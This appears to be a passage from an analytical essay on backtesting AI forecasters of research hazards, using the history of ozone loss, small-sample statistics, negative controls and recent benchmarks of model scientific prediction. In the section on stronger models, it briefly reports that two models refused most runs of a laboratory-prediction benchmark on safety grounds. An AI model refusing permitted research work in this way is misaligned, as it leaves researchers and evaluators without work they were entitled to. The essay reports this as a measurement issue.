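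The chemistry known in 1974 provides a good test of this ranking. Chloroform and trichloroethylene also contain chlorine, and chemists had found both in the air. But they contain hydrogen too, which allows oxidation to destroy most of them in the lower atmosphere. A good forecaster would have rated their danger to ozone well below that of CFCs. A forecaster that rated all three alike would have recognised only that chlorine can destroy ozone. These solvents can harm people in other ways, so they are useful controls only for questions about ozone.

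Porter doubts that anyone can reliably foresee such harms. He thinks the makers of CFCs did all the testing anyone could reasonably have expected, and that the best protection is a broad base of scientists who follow their curiosity. His view fits 1930 well but 1974 less well, because Molina and Rowland foresaw the harm about a decade before anyone announced a large loss of ozone. But they relied on Lovelock's measurements, which a forecaster in 1960 could not have found by reading because no one had made them yet. The forecaster's most useful output then might have been a request to measure CFCs in the air.

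### The Antarctic ozone hole

The first checks supported Molina and Rowland. In 1975 two groups sent up balloons and found that CFCs thinned out with altitude almost exactly as predicted. But nobody could detect a loss of ozone, and Clarkson recalls in *Ozone Puzzles* that this left the chlorine theories "in some difficulty" for years. According to Stolarski, though, the theory implied only a small decline by the mid-1980s, mostly around 40 km up, too small to detect among ozone's normal variations.

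In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a much larger loss. Their station at Halley Bay had measured ozone since the 1950s. The October average fell from 300 to 320 Dobson units (the standard measure of the ozone overhead) in the 1960s to below 200 by 1984. Stolarski puts the decline at 40%.

The familiar cycle could not explain this. Its second reaction needs single oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere near the pole, where the loss was occurring. Researchers eventually worked out a different sequence:

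1. In winter, strong winds trap the air over Antarctica in darkness. It cools to about −80 °C, and thin clouds form in the stratosphere.
2. Most of the chlorine there is normally locked up in two compounds that don't attack ozone, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). On the surfaces of the cloud particles these react to form chlorine gas:

$$\text{HCl} + \text{ClONO}_2 \rightarrow \text{Cl}_2 + \text{HNO}_3$$

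3. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which attack ozone and form ClO.
4. The ClO becomes so concentrated that its molecules join in pairs. Sunlight breaks up the pairs and frees the chlorine again, with no need for single oxygen atoms.

The models had left out the reactions on cloud surfaces. Molina and Rowland acknowledged in 1974 that they had considered only reactions between gases, and that almost nothing was known about reactions between chlorine and particles in the stratosphere.

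By December 1984, many pieces of this second puzzle had also been published. Scientists had known since the 1950s that winds isolate the air over Antarctica in winter. Porter and a colleague had described the pairing of ClO in 1953, when it seemed unimportant. Satellite observers had reported polar clouds in 1982. In 1984, Rowland's colleague Sato had found that chlorine nitrate reacted very quickly with hydrogen chloride in laboratory vessels. According to RealClimate, early measurements from a Japanese Antarctic station appeared that December, but few people appreciated their significance.

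A forecaster that connected these facts could have identified the polar clouds as a place where the models might be badly wrong, but it could hardly have calculated a 40% loss. Even after the discovery, adding very fast reactions of chlorine nitrate to the models did not fully explain how quickly the ozone disappeared.

### The right hazard and the wrong size

The early forecasts were far from what the Antarctic measurements showed:

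| Forecast or measurement | Change in ozone | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, 1974 | 7–13% loss | Worldwide, eventually, if production stayed constant |
| Forecast, 1984 | Possible 1% gain | Worldwide |
| Measured by 1984 | 40% loss | Halley Bay, October |
| Measured, 1989–99 | 53% loss | Halley Bay, October, compared with 1956–66 |
| Measured by 1995 | Almost 10% loss | Northern temperate zone, winter and spring |

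The 1974 forecast is Molina and Rowland's, as reported in Physics Today. *The Hole Story* (1992), an article in the opinion magazine Reason, gives the 1984 figure and attributes it to the US National Academy of Sciences. If the figure is right, the official estimate was at its most reassuring just before the Halley Bay findings were published.

Comparing 13% with 40% is slightly unfair, because the first number is a worldwide average and the second describes one place in one month. At its largest, the ozone hole now typically covers about 6% of the Earth's surface, so losing half the ozone there lowers the worldwide average by only about 3%. The 1974 forecast was therefore wrong mainly about where, when and how fast the worst losses would come, which matters a great deal to anything living under the hole.

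If testers asked only for the probability of "some loss by 1990", a forecaster who expected a barely measurable loss could score the same as one who expected the ozone hole. They could instead ask for the probability that any region would lose at least 5% of its ozone for a month, and the probability that any would lose at least 30%. Suppose a forecaster in 1974 answered 0.5 and 0.02. Both losses occurred, so the squared errors would be 0.25 and 0.96. Another forecaster might take Molina and Rowland's caveat about particles seriously, make some allowance for chemistry that nobody had studied, and answer 0.5 and 0.10. The second error would then be 0.81, which is still a bad score.

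The closing date matters as much as the wording. If the test had closed at the end of 1984, the 1974 warning would have looked like a probable false alarm, but by May 1985 it looked far too mild.

The 1974 forecast of a 7 to 13% loss cannot be checked against measurements, because production did not stay constant. Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to halve production, and by 1992 the industrial countries had agreed to end it by 1996. NASA Earth Observatory describes a simulation in which emissions of CFCs and similar gases grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020, and by 2040 ozone everywhere was as thin as in the Antarctic hole. A simulation is weaker evidence than a measurement, but this one suggests the danger without controls was greater than the forecast implied, partly because the forecast assumed no growth.

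### Bromine

The danger could also have been much worse if industry had used bromine instead of chlorine. Mother Jones' *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (2010) cites Crutzen's point that bromine is 45 times as effective as chlorine at destroying ozone. According to the magazine, the two elements seemed interchangeable when the chemical company DuPont began making CFCs, and if it had used bromine, the ozone hole might have covered the globe by the 1970s. The abstract of Crutzen's lecture *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995* says that mankind has been "very lucky" and that things could have been far worse.

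In that case the damage might have come before anyone understood it. Lovelock did not make his voyage until 1971, and no one worked out the chlorine cycle until 1973.

The literature of 1930 also contained a hint about bromine, which two chemists had mentioned in 1925 greatly speeds up the breakdown of ozone. A reader could not have known how much worse bromine would be in the stratosphere. But a forecaster assessing CFCs in 1930 should have considered similar products that industry might make instead, because a funder or regulator would want to know about those too. Industry later made bromine compounds called halons, and the controls agreed in 1992 covered them.

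## How much a handful of cases can prove

Suppose a forecaster with no leaked knowledge warned about every hazard in a backtest. How much that proves depends on how many hazards there were, how the testers chose them, and whether they also asked about harmless research.

To count successes, the testers have to turn probabilities into alarms. They could decide beforehand to treat any forecast of at least 20% for serious harm as an alarm. An alarm about a real hazard is then a hit, a lower forecast for one is a miss, and an alarm about harmless research is a false alarm. This scoring is fair only at test dates when the danger was foreseeable. A reasonable forecast for fission in December 1938 was about 4%, which would count as a miss.

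### A perfect score on a few hazards

If a forecaster misses a share $m$ of all hazards, it has a probability of $(1-m)^n$ of catching $n$ independent ones in a row. Statisticians usually rule out any value of $m$ that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The highest miss rate they can't rule out is then

$$m_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless, and they cite a similar warning about diagnostic tests that miss no cases in a small sample. A hazard forecaster is much like a diagnostic test, and the numbers are discouraging:

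| Hazards, all caught | Highest miss rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |

At 95% confidence, a forecaster that caught three hazards out of three could still miss nearly two-thirds of hazards overall. Fission, recombinant DNA and CFCs provide only two hazards to test, because the harm feared from recombinant DNA did not come. With ten hazards, a single miss raises the highest miss rate that can't be ruled out from 26% to 39%.

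Mao's astronomy pilot shows how unstable small samples are. Later papers took up all ten of the questions that one system wrote, which is consistent with a true rate from 69% to 100%. When Mao checked the same ten questions against a larger collection of papers, without human review of the labels, the count fell to eight. Later papers answered none of the first ten questions that a language model wrote unaided, but 15% of a larger set of 125. A system with a true rate of 15% would score zero out of ten about one time in five.

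### Telling a good forecaster from a poor one

A regulator may only want to know which of two forecasters to trust. Suppose a good forecaster catches 90% of hazards and a poor one catches 50%. Three hits out of three favour the good one by

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^3 \approx 5.8 \text{ to } 1$$

If the testers began with no idea whether a forecaster was good or poor, they should now be about 85% confident that it is good. If they thought beforehand that only one forecaster in ten was good, they should be about 39% confident.

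A miss is more informative than a hit. The odds that the forecaster is good rise by a factor of 1.8 with each hit and fall by a factor of 5 with each miss, so it takes nearly three hits to offset one miss. A short test is therefore better at identifying a poor forecaster than at confirming a good one.

Testing many models makes a perfect score less impressive. A poor model has a one in eight chance of catching all three hazards, so if a laboratory tries twenty versions of it, there is a 93% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The laboratory should report how many versions it tried.

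Smaller differences take far more cases to detect. To reliably distinguish a 90% hit rate from an 80% one, testers would need about 200 hazards for each forecaster, or somewhat fewer if both forecasters faced the same ones. There have been fewer than 200 research catastrophes in history. Mao reached a similar figure, about 209 questions per system, for confirming the apparent advantage of the system in the pilot.

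### Five test dates are not five cases

Testers could try to get more evidence from each discovery by asking about it at several dates. Three discoveries at five dates each would give fifteen answers, and fifteen hits would seem to put the miss rate at no more than 18%.

The answers about one discovery are not independent. If a forecaster predicted a fission weapon in late January 1939, it would very probably predict one in mid-1939, because it would have the same papers and a few more. A stray document about Hiroshima would also inflate all five of its answers on fission.

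Survey statisticians have a standard approximation for this problem. If the answers within a group of $k$ have a correlation of $\rho$, the group is worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With five dates and a correlation of 0.8, each discovery is worth about 1.2 cases, so all fifteen answers are worth fewer than four. Asking at several dates is still useful for seeing whether a forecaster responds to new evidence, but it adds very little to the number of cases.

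Different discoveries can overlap in the same way. For example, a forecaster that rates all radiation as dangerous would flag both X-rays and fission. Testers should choose hazards that differ in mechanism, even if that leaves them with fewer cases.

### Why a test made only of disasters is too easy

In a test made only of disasters, a program that always gave a probability of 1 would get the best possible Brier score.

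Weather and economic forecasters face a version of this problem. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out that the public tends to judge forecasts only after something extreme has happened. If people look only then, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy. For example, after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though a higher court later acquitted the scientists.

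Lerch and colleagues showed this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance. Another, the "extremist", took the same forecasts and added a large constant to each. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large over all the outcomes (6.96 against 0.67), but smaller over the highest 5% of them (1.61 against 2.12).

Adding harmless cases does not fully solve the problem if testers then judge the harmful and harmless cases separately. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by what happened is enough to create a bias. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 lines of research a 30% chance of causing harm, and exactly 30 of them do. The forecasts matched the actual rate of harm, but the forecaster will seem too complacent to someone who looks only at the 30 harmful cases and alarmist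 to someone who looks only at the other 70.

A 30% forecast for a real disaster doesn't show that the forecaster made a mistake. To check calibration, testers should group cases by forecast, for example by taking all those that received about 30% and counting how many proved dangerous. They can also compare the forecasts for hazards and controls to see how well the forecaster told them apart.

### Adding harmless research

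A better design gives each hazard several negative controls from the same period. It could work like this:

1. The testers choose the hazards and a test date for each.
2. For each hazard, they draw three other lines of research from journals or patents of that year, using a fixed rule, such as taking every fiftieth article in the same field.
3. They remove any that later proved dangerous, or whose effects are still in dispute.
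4. They ask about every line of research in the same words.

A fixed rule for choosing controls matters because testers who choose from memory will tend to pick subjects that now sound obviously safe. It also matters how closely the controls resemble the hazards. For fission, research on paint pigments would be an easy control and research on cosmic rays a harder one, because a forecaster that treats all radiation as suspect would not flag pigments but might flag cosmic rays. It is probably best to include both easy and hard controls and report their results separately.

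Suppose the test has 10 hazards and 30 controls, and the forecaster raises alarms about 9 of the hazards and 3 of the controls. Its estimated hit rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to nearly 100%. Its estimated false-alarm rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 27%. A program that always raised the alarm would have a false-alarm rate of 100%, so it would be easy to detect from its results on the controls.

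The test cannot show how often an alarm about new research would be right. Nine of the twelve alarms in the test were right, but only because the testers made a quarter of the cases dangerous. In practice, the share of correct alarms depends on the base rate $b$, the proportion of all research that is dangerous:

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)f}$$

Here $h$ is the hit rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are dangerous, using a forecaster with $h = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$. The forecaster catches 90 of the dangerous proposals and raises 990 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are right. If only 10 of the proposals are dangerous and the rates stay the same, fewer than 1% of its alarms are right.

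Nobody knows the true base rate. To estimate it, someone would have to draw a large random sample of past research, decide where one line of research ends and another begins, and follow each line to its consequences. The answer might also be out of date, because research today differs from research in 1930.

A figure of 8% would be excellent if each alarm led to a cheap experiment, such as feeding modified bacteria to mice, but very poor if each led to a ban.

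More controls would help a great deal, and they are much easier to find than catastrophes. If one proposal in a hundred is dangerous and the AI flags 90% of the dangerous ones, it must flag fewer than about 0.9% of the safe ones for at least half its alarms to be right. Testers could show this with about 330 controls if none of them produced a false alarm.

### Finding research that is known to be harmless

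Controls have to be harmless, which can be difficult to establish. While preparing its 2001 review of hazards, the European Environment Agency asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones.

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and found 88 alleged false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. To decide, they consulted reviews by international bodies, then reviews by national agencies, and finally individual journal articles.

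Only four cases qualified. A later account for the agency, by Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, lists the verdict on every case:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone loss |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
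| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude from their review that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that the review labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Such criteria could explain why it found so few false alarms. Even if every risk it labelled real is real, the number of false alarms could range from 4 to 36, depending on how the 32 unsettled cases turn out.

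The review also can't provide a false-alarm rate for a hazard forecaster. Its 88 cases are ones that critics had already complained about, not a sample of all warnings. It leaves out alarms that regulators ignored, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which large studies did not support. A forecaster that made that claim should lose marks for it. Regulators usually act only after a slow process that removes many weak warnings, whereas a language model could issue thousands in an afternoon.

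The four false alarms would be demanding controls, because the evidence at the time suggested danger. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 nobody could have known that the mechanism was irrelevant to humans. A forecaster that gave saccharin a 30% chance of causing cancer in people would have been sensible. However, two of the four, the 1976 swine flu and a maize disease, did not come from research. The fourth, food irradiation, was a false alarm only for people who eat the food.

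Ruling out a past catastrophe is easier than ruling out all harm. Scientists may argue for decades about whether a sweetener slightly raises the risk of cancer, but nobody would have overlooked a sweetener that killed tens of thousands of people at once. Many of the unsettled cases could therefore serve as controls if the question is only about sudden catastrophes, but not if it includes slow, widespread harms, since CFCs, for example, looked harmless for more than forty years.

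### Where more hazards could come from

Testers who want more hazards can include less catastrophic ones, such as leaded petrol, asbestos, thalidomide (a sedative that caused severe birth defects) and the insecticide DDT. All four did serious harm and are well documented. Some would also suit existing vintage models. For instance, the training text of the 1946 version of Ranke-4B ends after DDT had come into wide use but long before most people worried about it.

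However, these four substances harmed people or wildlife mainly by poisoning them. A forecaster could do well on all four by asking what each substance does to a living body. That question would not have helped it foresee a nuclear chain reaction, or a gas that harms people by destroying the ozone layer. Leaded petrol would hardly test foresight, because physicians had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and the uncertainty was about how much of it people would absorb.

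The European Environment Agency's histories would add more cases. The 14 in its 2001 review include benzene, PCBs and hormones used as growth promoters, as well as asbestos and ozone loss. Its 2013 volume has 20 case studies, according to IISD (2013), a research institute on sustainable development. Slides from CHE (2013), a network on health and the environment, list the questions that each case history answers, starting with when the first plausible warning appeared and where the knowledge came from. The answers could provide ready-made test dates, though hindsight may have influenced which dates were chosen.

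Not all of these histories are usable. The collapse of fish stocks and the spread of mad cow disease did not begin with a scientific discovery. The 2013 volume also covers nanotechnology and mobile phones, whose dangers are still disputed.

The largest sets of cases come from modern papers. Mao's larger set has 424 questions from automatic methods, and the test by Wu and colleagues has more than 17,000. Both are large enough to compare forecasters precisely, but they test whether a system can predict the course of science and don't involve harm. Modern sets can also be affected by selection by outcome. The 25 target topics in *BackTrend*, all from artificial intelligence and machine learning, all matured, so the test includes no topic that looked promising and then faded.

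| Cases | Number | Highest miss rate after a perfect score | Likeness to a research catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission and CFCs | 2 | 78% | Close |
| Those two with leaded petrol, asbestos, thalidomide and DDT | 6 | 39% | Mixed; mostly poisons |
| The agency's 2001 review | 14 | 19% | Mixed; some did not begin with research |
| Mao's larger set | 424 | 0.7% | None; no harm involved |

The percentages treat the cases as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each percentage also applies only to cases like those in its row. For example, a perfect score on Mao's questions would be almost no evidence that an AI could have forecast the hazards of fission.

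Testers could learn something from every case by sorting the hazards by severity and checking whether the forecaster's hit rate falls as the harm gets worse. A clear fall would be a reason to distrust its forecasts of catastrophes. But a steady hit rate would be only weak reassurance, because so few of the cases would be severe.

### Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them

However many cases testers collect, none will be a discovery that ended civilisation. Some philosophers think this distorts any risk estimate based on the past. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen, because nobody is left to observe the worst ones. They wrote about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. *A Pin and a Balloon* extends the idea to nuclear war and accidents at particle colliders.

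To put their main example in terms of planets, suppose that in each long period a planet has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and that life survives an eruption only 10% of the time. Of 1,000 inhabited planets, 500 have an eruption in the first period. Life survives on 50 of those and on all 500 planets without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still have life, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, 5.5 times as high.

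Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this calculation but thinks it leaves out half of the evidence. If the chance of an eruption were one in two, about one planet in 700 would still have life after eleven periods. If it were one in eleven, about 39% would. Long survival is therefore strong evidence that the chance is low, and Thomas shows that this evidence cancels the anthropic shadow.

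A short calculation shows why. Suppose the inhabitants of one planet find a single eruption in the last eleven periods. If $p$ is the chance of an eruption and $q$ is the chance of surviving one, the probability of that exact history is

$$p\,q\,(1-p)^{10}$$

This is about 72 times as high for $p = 1/11$ as for $p = 1/2$, whatever the value of $q$, because $q$ cancels. The inhabitants should therefore believe roughly what their record suggests.

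Thomas also compares the problem with ordinary survivorship bias. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found such people whether or not the diet helps. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. The dispute is partly about whether humanity's survival is more like the first case or the second.

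Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened here. The Martian can clearly treat the Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. A human has almost the same evidence, so Thomas thinks a human should reach the same conclusion. He expects some philosophers to disagree about how much a person can infer from the mere fact of being a particular observer. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that simply counting past catastrophes is probably acceptable, though its author admits they may be missing something.

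Thomas seems to have the better argument about how often such events happen. But this is little reassurance about research, because the relevant record is short. People have had nuclear weapons for about eighty years, and by the same formula as before, that long without a civilisation-ending catastrophe can't rule out a risk of up to 3.7% a year. Anyone who accepts the anthropic shadow would have less confidence in even that limit.

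Thomas's argument also doesn't show that a forecaster would recognise the worst dangers. In his model, fatal and survivable eruptions are the same kind of event, and whether an eruption is fatal is a matter of chance. But a research discovery that could kill everyone might work through a mechanism unlike anything in the record. A high hit rate on survivable hazards would then be little evidence that the forecaster could recognise such a discovery.

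Testers can partly fill this gap with dangers that people avoided by luck, if scientists can now establish what would have happened. For example, chemists could judge a forecast of what would have happened if manufacturers had used bromine instead of chlorine in refrigerants. Such cases would be harder to score than real disasters, but the dangers could be worse than anything people have lived through.

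## Whether success on past cases carries over to unprecedented science

A forecaster that did well on many past hazards, with no leaks, would have shown that it can recognise similar hazards, but a regulator would use it on research that nobody has done yet. The closest evidence on whether its success would carry over comes from tests of whether models can forecast science in general. The broadest is CUSP, which Wu and colleagues published in May 2026 and which covers 4,760 scientific advances.

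### What CUSP found

In CUSP, GPT-5.4 chose the right method from four options 79.2% of the time, but it correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49.1% of the time, and the dates it predicted were too late. One advance, from December 2025, was the finding that certain compounds make morphine and fentanyl relieve pain better in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 rated such a specific finding unlikely by that date and answered no. It also chose the wrong method and predicted the result for November 2029.

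CUSP also asked models to propose a method in their own words. A language model judge scored GPT-5.4's proposals 5.0 out of 10 overall but only 3.3 for "alignment", which Wu and colleagues interpret as a measure of how closely the proposals matched the methods that succeeded.

For hazards, the 79.2% probably overstates how well the model can identify mechanisms, because a regulator can't give it four routes to harm that include the right one. Without useful likelihoods, a funder with fifty proposals would get fifty plausible routes to harm and no way to decide which to investigate. Hazard questions also have deadlines, so a forecaster that expects discoveries too late will place some real hazards after the deadline and give them low probabilities.

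### How far to trust those numbers

Each yes-or-no question uses either a claim from a real paper, where the answer is "yes", or an altered copy of such a claim, where the answer is "no". Altered claims make up 57% of the questions, so always answering "no" would be right 57% of the time. But the published figures average the models' accuracy on the two kinds of claim, apparently with equal weight, and always answering "no" would score 50% on that measure. The models therefore did about as well as guessing, not worse.

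Some of the altered claims may be true, because the testers counted a claim as false if the original paper's abstract did not support it. One paper reported that in certain catalysts, interactions between metal atoms matter more than the oxide beneath them. The altered question was whether anyone would show this for particles smaller than 2 nanometres. GPT-5.4 found the paper online and answered "yes", which counted as an error. In a sample of 500 advances, GPT-5.4 with unrestricted web search got 96% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 60% of the yes-or-no questions. Since the model could look up the answers instead of forecasting them, many of those errors must come from the questions or from careless reading.

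People did better on the questions, though, so the questions do measure something. On 100 advances in AI, people got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, against 52.5% for GPT-4o with the same evidence. They also chose the right method 67% of the time, against 40% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o is a 2024 model, far weaker than today's best. The people also answered after the events, and may have half-remembered some of them despite instructions to skip any they recognised.

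The predicted dates are late partly because CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a model expected two advances in 2027, and one came early while the other has yet to happen. Only the early one can be in the test, so the model will look too pessimistic even if its dates are right on average.

According to a summary of the study under its earlier title, *Forecasting Scientific Progress with AI*, models forecast better when they could read more of the earlier literature, but still did worse than they did with full information. The gap was larger for highly cited advances. If citations are a rough guide to how much an advance changed its field, forecasts may be worst for the research that a regulator most needs to understand. Wu and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to whole fields or to changes of scientific paradigm.

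### What stronger models can do

Newer models are clearly better than chance at predicting individual experiments. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had twelve leading models rank real laboratory experiments by result from descriptions, for example ranking chemical additives by the yield they would give. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. Across 100 tasks from published papers, average scores ranged from 0.227 to 0.478. Twelve of the thirteen setups (one model was tested at two levels of effort) also beat random ranking on sixteen tasks from unpublished experiments. These tasks are an unusually clean test of prediction because no model could have read the answers.

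The models' rankings agreed with one another more closely (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). A regulator who finds that several models agree should therefore not treat them as independent experts. GPT-6 Astra scored no better at its highest effort setting than at its medium one, although it took nearly five times as long.

Two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, ended most of their runs by refusing on safety grounds, mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine. A hazard forecaster would have to discuss the kind of research that triggers these refusals. Testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have foreseen.

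A model can rank hypotheses well and still give them inaccurate probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) showed models the results of related biology experiments and asked how likely a hypothesis was to be true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would rate the true one higher about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. Yet their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low. A funder could use such a model to decide which proposals to examine first, but not to decide whether a risk is high enough to stop the work.

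Model forecasts would be more useful if the models' confidence indicated when they were likely to be wrong. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, asked fifteen models and a group of human experts to predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and the experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which outcomes were predictable. They were right about 5% of the time on those they considered least predictable and about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how predictable they rated the outcomes. By contrast, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that models were more often right when they were confident. A model's confidence may therefore indicate its accuracy in one field but not in another.

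Models do well when they have a closely related record to work from, which unprecedented research lacks. In *TasteVal* (2026), they predicted the scores of 1,173 AI experiments after seeing earlier experiments from the same series. Their error was halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows.

### Training on past cases

Training can improve forecasts considerably. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that combines a specially trained GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding papers. Given two ideas for research on language processing, it correctly picked the more successful one in 64.4% of cases, compared with 48.9% for human experts. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small trained models beat much larger untrained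 ones on a similar task, and some of the skill carried over to other areas of AI. For general news events, *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small model on about 2,100 past questions, which reduced its calibration error by 30% to 40%. This brought its overall score almost level with Claude Opus 4.5's (0.254 against 0.256, where lower is better).

These gains come from tests on past questions. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that one forecaster, trained on tens of thousands of questions from the news, has not yet been tried in live markets or expert tournaments.

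The most direct evidence on transfer to a new field comes from Igoe and colleagues, who trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. The three areas were how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Measured by Brier score, the model kept 70% of the fully trained model's performance when tested on drugs, but only 26% when tested on genetic variants. Its calibration carried over to the new area, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not.

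If a quarter of the proposals in a new field are dangerous, a forecaster that gives each one a 25% chance of being dangerous is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a funder decide which to stop. Even calibration may have carried over only because Igoe and colleagues made half the hypotheses true in every area. A hazard forecaster would also have to estimate what share of a new field's proposals are dangerous.

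### Fitting known cases and predicting new ones

Training on past cases raises an old question in the philosophy of science, which is whether a theory deserves less credit for facts its author already knew and built it to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell argued that a theory can't predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress only the ignorant.

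An example by Patrick Maher shows why many people side with Whewell. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand, also predicting heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last toss, because 99 correct predictions are very unlikely to be luck and that person probably has a reliable method. A regulator is in a similar position, because past hazards matter only as evidence about the next one.

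Suppose a team's forecaster misses the danger of CFCs. The team adds an instruction to check every product for chlorine, runs the test again, and the forecaster passes. The team does the same after every other miss until none are left. The final score is perfect because the team fitted the forecaster to known outcomes. With enough tuning, good and poor forecasters alike get a perfect score, so three hits out of three, which would favour a good forecaster by 5.8 to 1 without tuning, are no longer evidence that the forecaster is good.

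Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong here, and their answers lead to different advice. Peter Lipton blames fudging, meaning that people who have to fit known facts tend to bend their theories to do it, often without noticing. Some chemists once held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. When certain materials were found to gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. On Lipton's view, outsiders should read each instruction the team added and ask whether it makes sense apart from the case that prompted it. "Work out where a product ends up and what could break it down there" is a sensible general rule even though CFCs prompted it, whereas "Check for chlorine" is just a patch for the CFC case.

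Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, blame overfitting, which means matching the accidents of the known data so closely that predictions get worse. They suggest that fitting known facts is a poor method only when it fails to guard against this. One safeguard is a score that penalises a model for each of its $k$ adjustable settings:

$$\text{score} = \ln P(\text{data} \mid \text{best fit}) - k$$

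Suppose a rule with one setting assigns a probability of 0.8 to what actually happened in each of ten cases. Its score is $10 \ln 0.8 - 1 \approx -3.2$. A rule with six settings assigns 0.95 each time and scores $10 \ln 0.95 - 6 \approx -6.5$. The simpler rule has the higher score, so it should predict better even though it fits the past cases less well.

The formula needs far more than ten cases to be reliable, and it doesn't suit language models, which have billions of adjustable parameters. Some large models match noisy training data exactly and still predict well. *What is overfitting* (2021) connects this puzzle to the debate. Another of Hitchcock and Sober's examples suggests a more practical safeguard. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and then predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before building hers. If nobody can inspect the two theories, Penny's success is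 evidence that hers is not overfitted. A team could similarly tune its forecaster on some hazards and test it once on the others, but with so few hazards, the test set would be tiny.

John Worrall's view is the most encouraging for backtests. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that how well evidence supports a theory depends on whether anyone needed it to build the theory, not on which came first. Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it, but it still counts as a success for general relativity if he did not use it to build the theory. By the same reasoning, the atomic bomb of 1945 can be a real test for a forecaster built in 2026 if the forecaster's builders did not rely on that case. That condition is hard to meet completely, because everyone who builds a hazard forecaster has heard of Hiroshima and may design it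 around similar dangers without noticing.

Worrall also explains that evidence used only to set an adjustable part of a theory supports the adjusted version only if something else supports the core. So if testers use past hazards to choose the probability that triggers an alarm, those hazards justify the choice only if there is separate evidence that the forecaster's probabilities rise with danger.

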